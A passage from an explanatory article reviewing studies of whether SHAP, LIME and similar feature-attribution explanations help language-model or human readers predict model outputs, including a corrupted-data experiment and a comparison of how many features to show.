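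But these tasks may have been so hard that even a useful explanation would not have shown a benefit. Readers estimated the forecast error by choosing one of four ranges, and 29 of the 60 forecasts fell in the same one. Always choosing that range would give an accuracy of 48.3%, higher than readers achieved in any condition of the first two experiments. In the third, always answering "higher" would be correct in 28 of 60 cases, or 46.7%, not far below the readers' 53.3%. The experiments are also small. In the fourth, the data are compatible with the account multiplying the odds of a correct answer by anything from 0.75 to 4.61.

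The result for corrupted data is stronger. Lukassen and colleagues changed the previous weeks' consumption to values that made no sense for the season, such as very low use in winter. XGBoost produced a forecast, SHAP correctly attributed it to the corrupted values, and the written account presented it as reasonable. Readers noticed the problem half as often with the account as without it. The account made them more likely to call any forecast reliable, which helped slightly when the data were normal but did much more harm when the data were corrupted.

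Here, a faithful explanation can mislead. The SHAP values correctly described how XGBoost used the corrupted data, but the reader needed to know whether the data made sense. A separate warning about unusual inputs would address that, and Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing one before the written account.

The readers were language models, so the study doesn't establish that people would react the same way. Lukassen and colleagues cite related findings with people and other kinds of model. *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) reported lower accuracy with LIME or SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people accept more incorrect recommendations without improving the joint performance of person and machine.

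### How many features to show

Few of these studies vary K. ALMANACS always listed 25 tokens. LIME's original user tests, with six or ten words, didn't compare different lengths. Hong and Roth did compare one, two and three features, with GPT-5-mini as the reader. These are the average gains over their three models, in percentage points:

| Features shown | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
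| Sentences | 13.8 | between K = 1 and 3 not stated | 16.9 |
| Sentences with their top tokens | 8.6 | 7.4 | 8.1 |

Showing three sentences instead of one raised the gain by about 3 points. Individual tokens gave almost no gain at K = 1 or K = 2 and only a small one at K = 3. Adding the top token to the top sentence lowered the gain from 13.8 to 8.6, so a longer explanation isn't always better, even when it contains everything in the shorter one.

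The improvement from one sentence to three is hard to interpret because GPT-5-mini didn't have the passage. Three sentences contain more of the passage than one, so they are more likely to include the answer to the second question, whether or not the explained model used them. Hong and Roth compared MExGen's choices with random ones only at K = 1, so they can't separate the effect of showing more text from the value of the second and third attributions.

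The effect of K also depends on which changes the reader wants to predict. In a 200-word review, a top-ten list gives attributions for 5% of the words. If someone changes one word at random, it usually won't be on the list, and the reader's best guess is that the output will stay the same. That guess will often be right, but the reader could have made it without an explanation. A longer list would help most with changes to words of moderate influence, if their attributions are accurate and the words don't interact.

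None of these studies varied the number of features shown to people who were predicting a language model's behaviour. The evidence from Hong and Roth comes from one dataset, three values of K and an automated reader. It supports using whole sentences over single tokens more clearly than it supports any particular K. A direct test would be to fit one explanation with all the features, show different people different numbers of them, and ask everyone to predict the effects of the same new edits.
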